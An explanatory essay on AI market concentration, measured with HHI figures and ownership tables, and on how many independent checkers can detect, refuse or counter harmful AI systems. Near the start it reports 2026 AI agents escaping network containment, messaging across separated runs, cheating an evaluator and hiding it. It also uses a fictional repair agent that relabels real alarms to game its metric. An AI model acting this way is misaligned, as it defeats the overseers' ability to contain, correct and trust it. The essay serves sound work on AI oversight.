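# Market concentration in AI and the number of independent organisations able to check powerful systems

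## What does it mean to check a powerful AI system?

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and many people depend on these models. More than one billion people use conversational AI every week, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). Having so few developers raises the usual economic worry that customers will pay too much, but it also raises a worry about safety. If one of these systems starts to do serious damage, somebody outside the company that built it may have to notice, refuse to go along with it, or limit the harm. An industry with few companies might contain few organisations able to do that.

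### Misaligned systems and misused systems

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. One of the clearest public cases began in May 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing AI agents (programs that take many steps on their own towards a goal) on cybersecurity tasks. Over about two months, agents got round the network restrictions meant to contain them, exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly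 established.

The UN AI panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" to mean a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue instead that the OpenAI incident was mainly a failure of corporate oversight, and that treating it as a technical mystery draws attention away from the company's liability. The two readings overlap, since the panel also concluded that the incident involved neglect of basic cybersecurity. If Tucker and colleagues are even partly right, anyone checking a powerful AI system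 has to examine the company as well as the model.

A misused system does what its user wants, but the user's aim is harmful or illegitimate. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Such misuse does not require any fault in the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between intentional misuse and unintended system behaviour, and they want outside auditors to examine both.

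### Detecting, refusing and countering

A "checker" is any organisation that can do something about a misaligned or misused AI system, such as a rival developer, an auditor, a government body, a research group, a supplier, a customer or a news outlet. A checker can detect (find and expose a problem), refuse (decline to supply or take part) or counter (limit the harm with its own capabilities).

Suppose a developer called Norvane sells an AI agent that plans repairs for electricity companies. Norvane trained the agent to keep the number of recorded faults low, and the agent learned to do this by relabelling some genuine alarms as broken sensors. The fault count falls and customers are happy, but transformers overheat without anyone noticing.

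A university group obtains a copy of the agent, runs it on a simulated grid with 200 planted faults, and publishes its finding that only 140 reach the operator's screen. This detection doesn't by itself change anything on a real grid. Two electricity companies that were about to sign with Norvane then refuse to do so, and the cloud company that rents Norvane its computers refuses to host the agent until Norvane retrains it. These refusals stop the problem from spreading, but a third electricity company installed the agent eighteen months ago and has since let its repair planners go, so it cannot simply switch the agent off. Its engineers instead counter the problem by removing the agent's permission to edit alarm records and buying another developer's monitoring system, which reads the raw sensor data and restores the missing alarms. Countering the agent this way requires a tool roughly as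 good at reading a grid as the agent is.

Misuse changes which of these checks matters most. If a minister orders the agent to black out districts that voted for the opposition, the agent is working exactly as its user wishes. A test for relabelled alarms will find nothing, and the user has every reason to keep quiet, so a refusal by Norvane, the cloud company or the grid's own engineers matters much more.

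### What a checker needs

A checker needs access, technical skill, independence, an incentive to act, and either authority or capability. If any one of these is missing, the check in the Norvane story can fail.

If the university group has only an ordinary customer's access, it can send the agent questions and read the tidy repair schedules that come back, but it cannot see the relabelled alarms inside the electricity companies' networks. Brundage and colleagues found that, in December 2025, most outside testers of real frontier models similarly had only "black-box" access, meaning that they could send inputs and see outputs. A few government institutes had begun to see internal documents and the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

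Checking a system takes expertise as well as access. A newspaper with leaked alarm logs can't interpret them if nobody on its staff can tell a relabelled alarm from a broken sensor. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, which is one reason the paper favours private auditors under public supervision.

Now suppose that Norvane hires its own auditor, provides most of that auditor's income and can pick a different one next year. The auditor may well find the 60 missing alarms but play them down as a calibration issue. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens in financial auditing when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators likewise depend on developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes for funding.

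An organisation can be independent and still have no reason to speak up. A rival developer doesn't depend on Norvane and would normally be glad to embarrass it. But if the rival trained its own repair agent in the same way and suspects it has the same flaw, it has more to lose by speaking up than by staying silent.

Finally, an inspector from the energy ministry might have full access, expert staff, a public salary and a strong desire to act, but no legal power beyond writing letters. Norvane can ignore the letters and carry on selling.

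No single organisation has to hold all five. The newspaper cannot stop anything, but its readers include electricity companies that can cancel contracts. When one organisation finds a problem, another that can act on it has to learn of it soon enough to do so.

### Control as the power to stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) examines this link between finding a problem and stopping it. The paper defines control as belonging to identifiable people and institutions who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or limit what follows while that can still change the outcome. They must also be held accountable if they fail to act when they should. Being able to warn, audit or publish is not enough to meet this definition.

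The paper separates technical control (whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so). Norvane's agent could have a working off switch and still be out of institutional control, because nobody who knows about the alarms has the authority to use the switch.

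Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different groups hold the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them, with no structure connecting these groups. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, while independent evaluators examine the systems and issue warnings. Investors could factor risk into their valuations but more often reward speed, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. At most laboratories, according to the paper, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

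In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and pointed to bank supervisors as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues, whose main comparison is also with bank supervision, reply that the plan leaves out three things a bank supervisor has: an income the bank cannot cut off, known steps of escalation from question to warning to order, and a final power such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

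The paper also reports an awkward case from banking. The Swiss supervisor FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Authority can therefore fail because a supervisor is unwilling to use it. It can also fail because people understand a problem too late. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, even though they worked inside the company.

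The paper draws its support from governance theory and from fifty older mechanisms, such as referees, product recalls and quarantine, which it offers as illustrations. It accepts that none of the theory establishes that its proposals would work, and it discloses that three of its authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. These limits don't undermine its definition, which only sets out what would count as control. But the definition is demanding. The university group in the Norvane case controls nothing by this standard, although its test set off every refusal that followed. The broader word "checker" is more useful for counting who can contribute, and the stricter definition for judging whether their contributions together amount to control.

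### Three senses of concentration

"Concentration" also has several meanings. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, a forum post, separates three of them:

- Concentration of development: how far a few organisations dominate the making of the most advanced models.
- Concentration of service provision: how few companies host models and give users access to them.
- Concentration of control: how few people or organisations decide what AI systems actually do.

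Development, service provision and control can be concentrated to different degrees. Norvane might train the only good repair agent, license it to thirty local firms that run it, and leave three hundred electricity companies to set its tasks. Development would then be fully concentrated, service provision fairly spread out, and control even more spread out. In October 2024, Barnett judged that development was becoming concentrated and services were consolidating, but that control looked more diffuse.

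The distinction matters to Barnett because of a common fear about misalignment, that all powerful AI systems might act together towards a single goal and seize power. Barnett argues that this is less plausible if many users direct the systems towards different tasks, even if only a few companies trained them.

A reader objected that the three senses form a chain of dependence, in which whoever holds the hardware and software can cut everyone else off. Barnett answered with the example of Amazon, which owns the servers it rents out but gives customers wide discretion over what they run, because it needs their money and cannot use all the machines itself. Contracts and law could further strengthen customers' position, much as they protect money in a bank account. Barnett conceded that observers might be wrong about who holds control, since a government could nationalise AI by passing a law.

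Amazon's position applies well to ordinary business but less well to emergencies, when checks matter most and a developer or government may put something else ahead of revenue. The argument also does not account for flaws that Norvane trains into its agent, which reach every customer no matter who directs it. Three hundred electricity companies could each direct the agent differently and still all lose the same alarms.

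### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. US competition agencies generally regard a market scoring between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

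Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. Four firms with 25% each have an HHI of 4 × 25² = 2,500, so the effective number is 4. If the same four firms hold 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the HHI is 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200, and the effective number drops to about 2.4 because squaring gives the largest firm most of the weight.

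| Market shares | Firms | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 4 | 4,200 | 2.4 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% (the two smallest merge) | 3 | 4,400 | 2.3 |
| 81%, and nineteen firms with 1% each | 20 | 6,580 | 1.5 |

The market in the bottom row has twenty firms but is far more concentrated than a market of three equal firms, which would score about 3,333. The merger in the third row adds 200 points. The U.S. Department of Justice presumes that a merger adding more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is likely to enhance market power.

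### Why a count of firms is not a count of checkers

The HHI and the effective number describe sellers in a market, but many organisations that check AI systems sell nothing in that market. Six organisations took action over Norvane's agent: a university group, three electricity companies, a cloud company and the developer of the monitoring system. At most one of them, the developer, competes with Norvane, so an index of market shares would leave out the other five.

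The same index can also overstate how many organisations are able to check a system. A rival with 20% of the market adds to the effective number even if it has never seen the inside of Norvane's agent. Two rivals that rent computers from the same cloud company count as two firms, but one threat from that company might silence both. Rivals can even make one another less alert to risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some developers judge a new model's risk by comparing it with competitors' models, and warns that such shifting baselines could let overall risk rise undetected.

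Weighting organisations by market share is also wrong for some kinds of check. A laboratory with ten staff and a good test can detect the relabelled alarms as well as a very large company can. But countering a system takes capability and often a great deal of computing power, so concentration in computing power probably matters more for countering than for detection.

The panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This still favours having many observers, provided that they share what they see and do not all miss the same faults. But a competition authority would learn little from the HHI about how many such observers there are. If the two smallest firms in Norvane's market merged, the index would rise by 200 points, but the number of checkers might not change if neither firm had ever examined a competitor's product. The index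 would also stay the same if Norvane became the university group's main funder, even though the group could become less independent as a result.

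## How concentrated is the AI industry, and how many of its firms are independent?

The AI industry is made up of several markets, though people often speak of it as one. A chatbot relies on at least four kinds of firm: a developer that trained the model, a cloud company that rents out the computers that run it, a chip designer that designed the processors in those computers, and a manufacturer that made the processors. Some of these layers are close to monopoly and others are fairly open. Firms also own shares in firms in other layers and buy from them, so there can be fewer independent firms than company names.

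### Why frontier AI tends towards few firms

Economists expect few sellers where a product costs a lot to create and little to copy. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) applies this reasoning to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A developer pays a very large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each field, and a low cost each time somebody uses it. If training costs $5 billion, a developer with ten million paying customers has to recover $500 from each, while a rival with a hundred million has to recover only $50. The larger firm can charge less or spend the difference on its next model. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so the developer can spread its costs over many industries.

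These fixed costs have risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power behind leading models grew about fourfold a year over fifteen years, while spending on it grew about threefold a year. Computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. In April 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that the figure would move towards $5 or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, quote this forecast in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). If training costs triple while the market stays the same size, it can support fewer developers. But the AI market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not say whether it or training costs would grow faster.

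Serving users has also become expensive. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and about half to serve its products. Because serving costs grow with the number of users, a large developer has less of an advantage over a small one than training costs alone would suggest.

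Chips, data and skilled people are scarce, and a firm that has one of them finds it easier to get the others. Large technology companies hold emails, videos and search records that outsiders cannot copy. Researchers prefer to work where they have enough computers for their experiments, so a new firm has to pay extra to hire them. Korinek and Vipra cite a rise in the share of AI PhDs going into industry, from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. This shift probably leaves universities with fewer people who could examine the industry's products.

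An established developer benefits from its users because their conversations provide training data and habit keeps them from switching. Korinek and Vipra note that both effects also helped earlier digital platforms such as Facebook. Those platforms also became more useful to each member as others joined, but ChatGPT users gain little when others join. Extra data may even help a lagging firm more than the leader, if the leader has already learned most of what it can from such data. Korinek and Vipra worry more about feedback in AI development, where the developer with the best model can use it to write code and speed up research for the next one. If this advantage grows with each round, the leader will pull away from its competitors.

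A company strong in chips, cloud computing or office software can build or fund an AI developer. Google designs its own chips, trains its own models and puts them into its search engine and email. This vertical integration can lower prices, because separate firms no longer each add a profit margin. It also lets the owner deny rivals computing power or access to customers.

### The competitive market of 2024, and what happened next

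The AI market looked competitive in 2024. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people choose the better of two models' answers. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three within 17 months. Many observers noted that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, as economists would expect when firms selling near-identical products keep undercutting one another.

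The figure of 14 counts companies that had passed the original GPT-4, which was then eighteen months old. Matching the leader was harder, and fewer companies could build one of the very best models. Under the leaderboard's formula, which converts a gap in ratings into a chance of winning, the best model of September 2024 (rated 1,316) would beat the runner-up (1,300) about 52% of the time and the original GPT-4 (1,186) about 68% of the time.

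Staying at the frontier has since become much more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Some smaller developers had already given up their independence by 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. In 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, the best example of a successful new entrant. SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. A new developer might still be able to enter the market as xAI did, but it would need far more money than xAI did in 2023.

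### Concentration at each layer

The table below uses older market shares where recent ones are not available. An HHI marked "at least" leaves out firms whose shares are missing, each of which would add to the total. The US threshold for high concentration is an HHI of 1,800.

| Layer and market definition | Date | Largest shares | HHI | Effective number | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
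| Chip design: data-centre graphics processors | Early 2024 | Nvidia 98% | At least 9,600 | 1.0 | Unclear |
| Chip manufacture: contract chipmaking of all kinds | Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | 5,300 to 5,400 | 1.9 | Up |
| Cloud: business spending on cloud infrastructure of all kinds | Q3 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,360 | 7.4 | Flat or down |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Q4 2025 | Five firms 71% | At least 1,150 | At most 8.7 | Up since early 2024 |
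| Frontier models: computing power that five developers use | December 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19% | About 2,220 | 4.5 | Probably down |
| Use: spending on generative AI | End of 2023 | OpenAI 39%, Microsoft 30%, Google 7% | At least 2,470 | At most 4.0 | Probably down for business use |

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of 98% for Nvidia's share, which leaves out the chips that Google designs for itself. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's total comes from its own chips. Those chips therefore make up about 19% of the world total, so Nvidia can have at most 81%. If Nvidia had 81%, the HHI would be about 6,900. The 98% and 81% figures cover different markets, so the difference between them does not show a trend. Buyers do seem to have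 gained an alternative, though, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

Chip manufacture has become more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many other designers, reached a record 72.5% market share in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), so its share was lower in 2023. The shares of Samsung and China's SMIC come from Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). All three companies' shares include chips for phones and cars as well as for AI, so TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips may be higher.

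Cloud computing is the least concentrated layer with nearly complete market share data. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter of 2026, when the market was worth $168 billion. SpaceX/xAI (3%) and Anthropic (2%) entered the top ten for the first time. The three largest companies together held 61%, down from 63% in 2025. TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends* also gives their share as 61% in the third quarter of 2023, while Synergy Research Group's *AI Helps to Stabilize Quarterly Cloud Market Growth Rate* originally put it at 66%. By either figure, their combined share was no higher in 2026 than in 2023.

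Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. General cloud services are a poor guide to who controls the most important machines for AI, so this rise is the more worrying trend for anyone who wants outsiders to be able to counter a harmful system.

The HHI for frontier models is calculated as if five developers made up the whole market: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX/xAI. Including Chinese developers, or the makers of open-weight models that trail the leaders, would lower the HHI. The estimates are also rough. Google DeepMind may have used the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, so it could have been well ahead of OpenAI or well behind. Still, OpenAI had a clear technical lead in 2023, but by the end of 2025 it had at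 most a narrow lead in computing power. This trend could reverse, since Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole in 2025.

The figures for AI use are the least reliable. Korinek and Vipra's shares of spending on generative AI date from the end of 2023, when Microsoft's AI products ran on OpenAI's models. Counting the two companies as one source, with a combined 69%, raises the HHI from at least 2,470 to at least 4,810 and lowers the effective number from at most four to about two. By the third quarter of 2026, business customers had more choice. In the cloud ranking Haranas reports, Anthropic has 2% of the market and OpenAI about 1%, although these rounded figures probably leave out models that customers buy through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumer use is harder to judge. OpenAI serves around one billion people, but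 many may also use other chatbots, so this number does not give its market share.

Concentration also affects customers' ability to stop using a model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a bank that has built an important service on one outside model and has never rehearsed working without it. The bank may know that the model is faulty and still be unable to switch it off. When many banks rely on the same few models, they share a weakness that no single bank can see or fix. In April 2025 the UK's Financial Policy Committee named this kind of concentration as a possible source of risk to the whole financial system.

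### Who owns, supplies and buys from whom

Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several models on sale can depend on the same cloud company, chip supplier or distribution platform. The next table lists the main links between seven large firms. The investments shown are those on public record by January 2025.

| Firm | Has invested in | Gets computing power from | Provides computing power to |
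|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI ($13.75 billion) | Its own data centres, mostly with Nvidia chips, and smaller cloud companies | OpenAI |
| Amazon | Anthropic ($8 billion) | Its own data centres, with its own and Nvidia's chips | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Alphabet (Google) | Anthropic ($2.55 billion), SpaceX | Its own data centres, mostly with its own chips, and SpaceX | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI |
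| Nvidia | Cohere, Hugging Face, Inflection AI | – | Most of the others, as chip supplier |
| OpenAI | – | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, but also Amazon and Google | – |
| Anthropic | – | Amazon, Google and SpaceX | – |
| SpaceX/xAI | – | Mostly its own data centres | Anthropic, Google |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two fastest-growing developers, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI notes that xAI was the only specialist AI developer to own most of its computing power before SpaceX bought the company. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depend on other companies for computing power, and some of those companies compete with them. The FTC noted that each of the three cloud companies that invested in OpenAI or Anthropic also develops its own AI models.

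Some of these ties have loosened. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies confirmed the arrangement in 2023. OpenAI now also rents cloud capacity from Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, and it renegotiated its revenue sharing with Microsoft in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Having several suppliers protects a developer against a threat from any one of them, but it also means more companies earn money from the developer's growth and so have a reason to stay quiet about its faults.

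### What the FTC found about rights and influence

Investment figures alone do not show what an investor can do. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to provide internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025. The staff had to protect business secrets, so many findings refer only to "at least one" partnership.

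The cloud companies received equity and a share of revenue, but not ordinary ownership. Public reporting indicated that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. The partnerships gave the cloud companies other ways to influence developers. At least one let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The staff noted that companies used these rights to different extents.

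Much of the money also came back to the investors. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and at least $3 billion on Google's, and OpenAI committed "billions" to Microsoft. At least one agreement in effect stopped a developer from releasing a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers.

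The FTC found that the partnerships also gave cloud companies access to model specifications, development methods, and plans for testing and deployment. At least one cloud company received customer numbers and weekly revenue figures, and in at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other's teams. In 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computers and data to continue the work itself.

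The study was about competition, though it left a full assessment of the effects on competition to later work. It did not examine whether a partner would report a dangerous model, but its findings are relevant because they describe a checker with excellent access and skill but a poor incentive. A cloud company may see a fault months before any university group could, but publishing the fault would reduce the value of the company's own investment and might lose it a large customer.

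But a cloud company can act in private, and the documents suggest that at least one had the leverage to do so. As the previous section described, Barnett argues that cloud companies will leave their customers alone because they need the customers' money. Yet one cloud company in the FTC study calculated that it could resell the computers or use them itself if its AI partner ran out of funds. Another document from 2023 describes a cloud company that could not meet demand even from smaller AI developers. When computing power is that scarce, a supplier can do without any one customer, while a developer would struggle to replace its supplier. The supplier could use this leverage to insist on a repair, or to punish a developer that criticised it.

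### From six firms to two or one

Six of the firms above train their own models: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and SpaceX/xAI. How many are independent depends on which links between firms count.

- **No links.** There are six firms.
- **Investments on record by January 2025.** Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so those two form one group. Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic, and Google had held a stake in SpaceX since 2015, so those four form another. That makes two groups.
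- **Rented computing power as well.** OpenAI rents from Amazon and Google as well as from Microsoft, which joins the two groups into one.

Counting every link is too strict for most purposes. Amazon and Google compete hard with each other, and a non-voting stake does not let either run Anthropic. Most of the six depend on Nvidia, but a shared chip supplier reduces independence only if Nvidia, or a government that controls its sales, is willing to use that position. Two firms that buy Nvidia's chips can still criticise each other in public. The count of two is more useful for judging who has a financial reason to keep quiet. The count of one matters mainly when computing power is scarce, because a developer that angered one supplier might struggle to find another.

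Google DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceX/xAI together used about 55% of the five frontier developers' computing power. Applying the same adjustment and treating them as one firm would raise the HHI from about 2,220 to 4,130 and reduce the effective number of developers from 4.5 to 2.4. Since Google does not control Anthropic or SpaceX, the true figures probably lie in between.

Independence also depends on which developer needs checking. If one of Anthropic's models had a serious fault, Amazon and Google would have investments to protect, and SpaceX would want to keep Anthropic as a tenant. At most OpenAI and Microsoft would have no such ties to Anthropic, and they are tied to each other. If the fault were in one of OpenAI's models, Microsoft would have the clearest conflict of interest, and Amazon and Google would want to keep OpenAI as a customer. At most Anthropic and SpaceX/xAI could speak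 up without harming their own investments or customers.

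## Does a larger number of checkers make a check stronger?

Whether six independent firms are a stronger check than two depends on what the firms have to do. One organisation is enough to expose a fault, so having more of them helps. But refusing to supply something harmful works only if nobody else supplies it, so extra organisations can make refusal less effective. The number of organisations also affects the cost of buying everyone's silence, which economists have studied in newspapers and television.

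### How the chances add up

In the earlier example, the invented developer Norvane has a repair agent that hides genuine alarms from electricity companies. Suppose that n groups test the agent, that each has a probability p of finding the fault, and that their results are independent. Each group misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p = 0.2, the chance that at least one group finds the fault is 20% with one group, 49% with three and 74% with six. Each additional group adds less than the one before. The second adds 16 percentage points and the sixth adds about 7.

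Refusal, by contrast, becomes a weaker check as the number of interchangeable suppliers grows. Suppose the minister who wants to black out opposition districts could get a suitable agent from any of n developers, and so needs only one of them to agree. If each developer refuses with probability r, independently of the others, they all refuse with probability r^n. With r = 0.7, a single developer blocks the plan 70% of the time, but three block it only 34% of the time and six only 12%. This makes it hard to judge how much one company's refusal achieves, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

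The result changes again if the minister needs every party's consent. The plan might require a developer to supply the agent, a cloud company to run it and the grid's engineers to connect it. Any one of them can then stop the plan, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Nuclear security relies on this principle. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that a "two-man rule" is routine in handling nuclear weapons, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule.

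| Number of organisations | At least one detects the fault (20% each) | All interchangeable suppliers refuse (70% each) | At least one necessary party refuses (70% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 97% |
| 6 | 74% | 12% | 99.9% |

Real projects combine the last two columns. An AI project needs chips, cloud computing and a model, but it can often choose among several suppliers of each. Suppose it needs the only available chipmaker and any one of six interchangeable cloud companies, and each company refuses with probability 0.7. The chipmaker alone blocks the project 70% of the time. The chance that all six cloud companies refuse raises this to only about 74%. A monopoly can therefore be the most useful layer for blocking a project, provided that the monopolist is willing to refuse.

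The count must also include only suppliers that could do the job. If six developers sell repair agents but only two of those agents can operate a grid, the chance that the minister meets a complete refusal is 49%, not the 12% it would be if all six could.

These formulas don't apply to countering a harmful system, because the checkers' strengths can add together. In Bunn's example, five guards face three attackers. The defenders are in serious trouble if one guard is secretly on the attackers' side, but one traitor among twenty guards should make little difference. The same reasoning suggests that one strong developer may counter a harmful agent better than six weak ones.

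### The unilateralist's curse

Suppliers can fail to block a harmful project even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of N people who care only about the common good and can each take some step alone. The step has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and each person acts if their own estimate is positive.

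Suppose the step is harmful, so V* is negative. Let F(x) be the probability that a person's error is no greater than x. A person holds back if the error is too small to make the step look good, which happens with probability F(−V*). All N people hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, so somebody acts with probability 1 − F(−V*)^N. This is the refusal formula with F(−V*) in place of r.

If the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value, V*, is −1, each person holds back 84% of the time and mistakenly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes the mistake is about 50% with four people and about 65% with six. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

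They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias towards action. They could share their evidence first, hold a majority vote or defer to an existing law. Even without communicating, each person could reason that their own decision matters only if everybody else has held back, and so demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, the best rule is to act only on estimates above 0.54 in a group of two and above 1 in a group of four.

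For AI suppliers, conformity could make a large difference. If six developers each have a 70% chance of refusing to serve the minister and decide separately, they all refuse 12% of the time. If they follow a common rule that has a 70% chance of forbidding the work, they all refuse 70% of the time. But a bad common rule would make them all agree to serve the minister at once.

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with the same access presumably opposed a leak, so conformity would have kept him silent. They concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, but suggest that people may remember unilateral acts that went well more readily than those that went badly. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, puts much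 more weight on that concession. Another, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, objects that people wrongly assume the curse affects every kind of agent, when rational ones can allow for it.

The case for conformity seems stronger when deciding whether to supply a dangerous system than when deciding whether to expose one. If the university group wrongly accuses Norvane, other groups can repeat its test and correct the mistake, but nobody can undo a blackout that has already cut power to a hospital. The exception is a fault that attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. A group that finds such a fault has good reason to consult others before publishing.

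The curse also applies to vetoes, but in reverse: when a project needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic party decides. If each of six parties wrongly objects to 5% of harmless projects, at least one will object to 26% of them. Requiring many parties' consent would therefore stop the minister's blackout almost every time, but it would also delay many ordinary repairs.

### False alarms

The same arithmetic weakens detection, because each added checker raises the chance of a false alarm. If six independent checkers each have a 5% chance of reporting a fault in a sound product, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them will.

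Suppose 100 out of 1,000 repair agents have a serious fault. A single checker that detects 20% of faults would correctly accuse 20 agents and wrongly accuse 45, so 31% of the agents it accused would be faulty. Six such checkers would together catch 74 of the faulty agents, but would also accuse about 238 sound ones. Only 24% of the accused agents would be faulty, and electricity companies might start ignoring accusations altogether.

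They could instead wait until two of the six checkers agree. This would reduce the number of wrongly accused agents to about 30, but the number of faulty agents caught would fall to 34. It would be better for a second group to repeat the first group's test on the accused agent. The second group would then know where to look, and may be much more likely to find a real fault than it was at the start. This requires the first group to publish its method and the second to have access to the agent.

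### Why six guards may be worse than two

So far, we have assumed that each checker's ability does not depend on how many others there are. Scott Sagan challenged this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about proposals to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that extra guards could reduce security in three ways.

One way extra components can reduce safety is through a common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component. In Sagan's example, a second aircraft engine can keep a plane flying if the first stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If each engine also had an unrealistically high 10% chance of failing, two engines would be the safest choice. A plane would crash 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with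 two and 11.5% with three.

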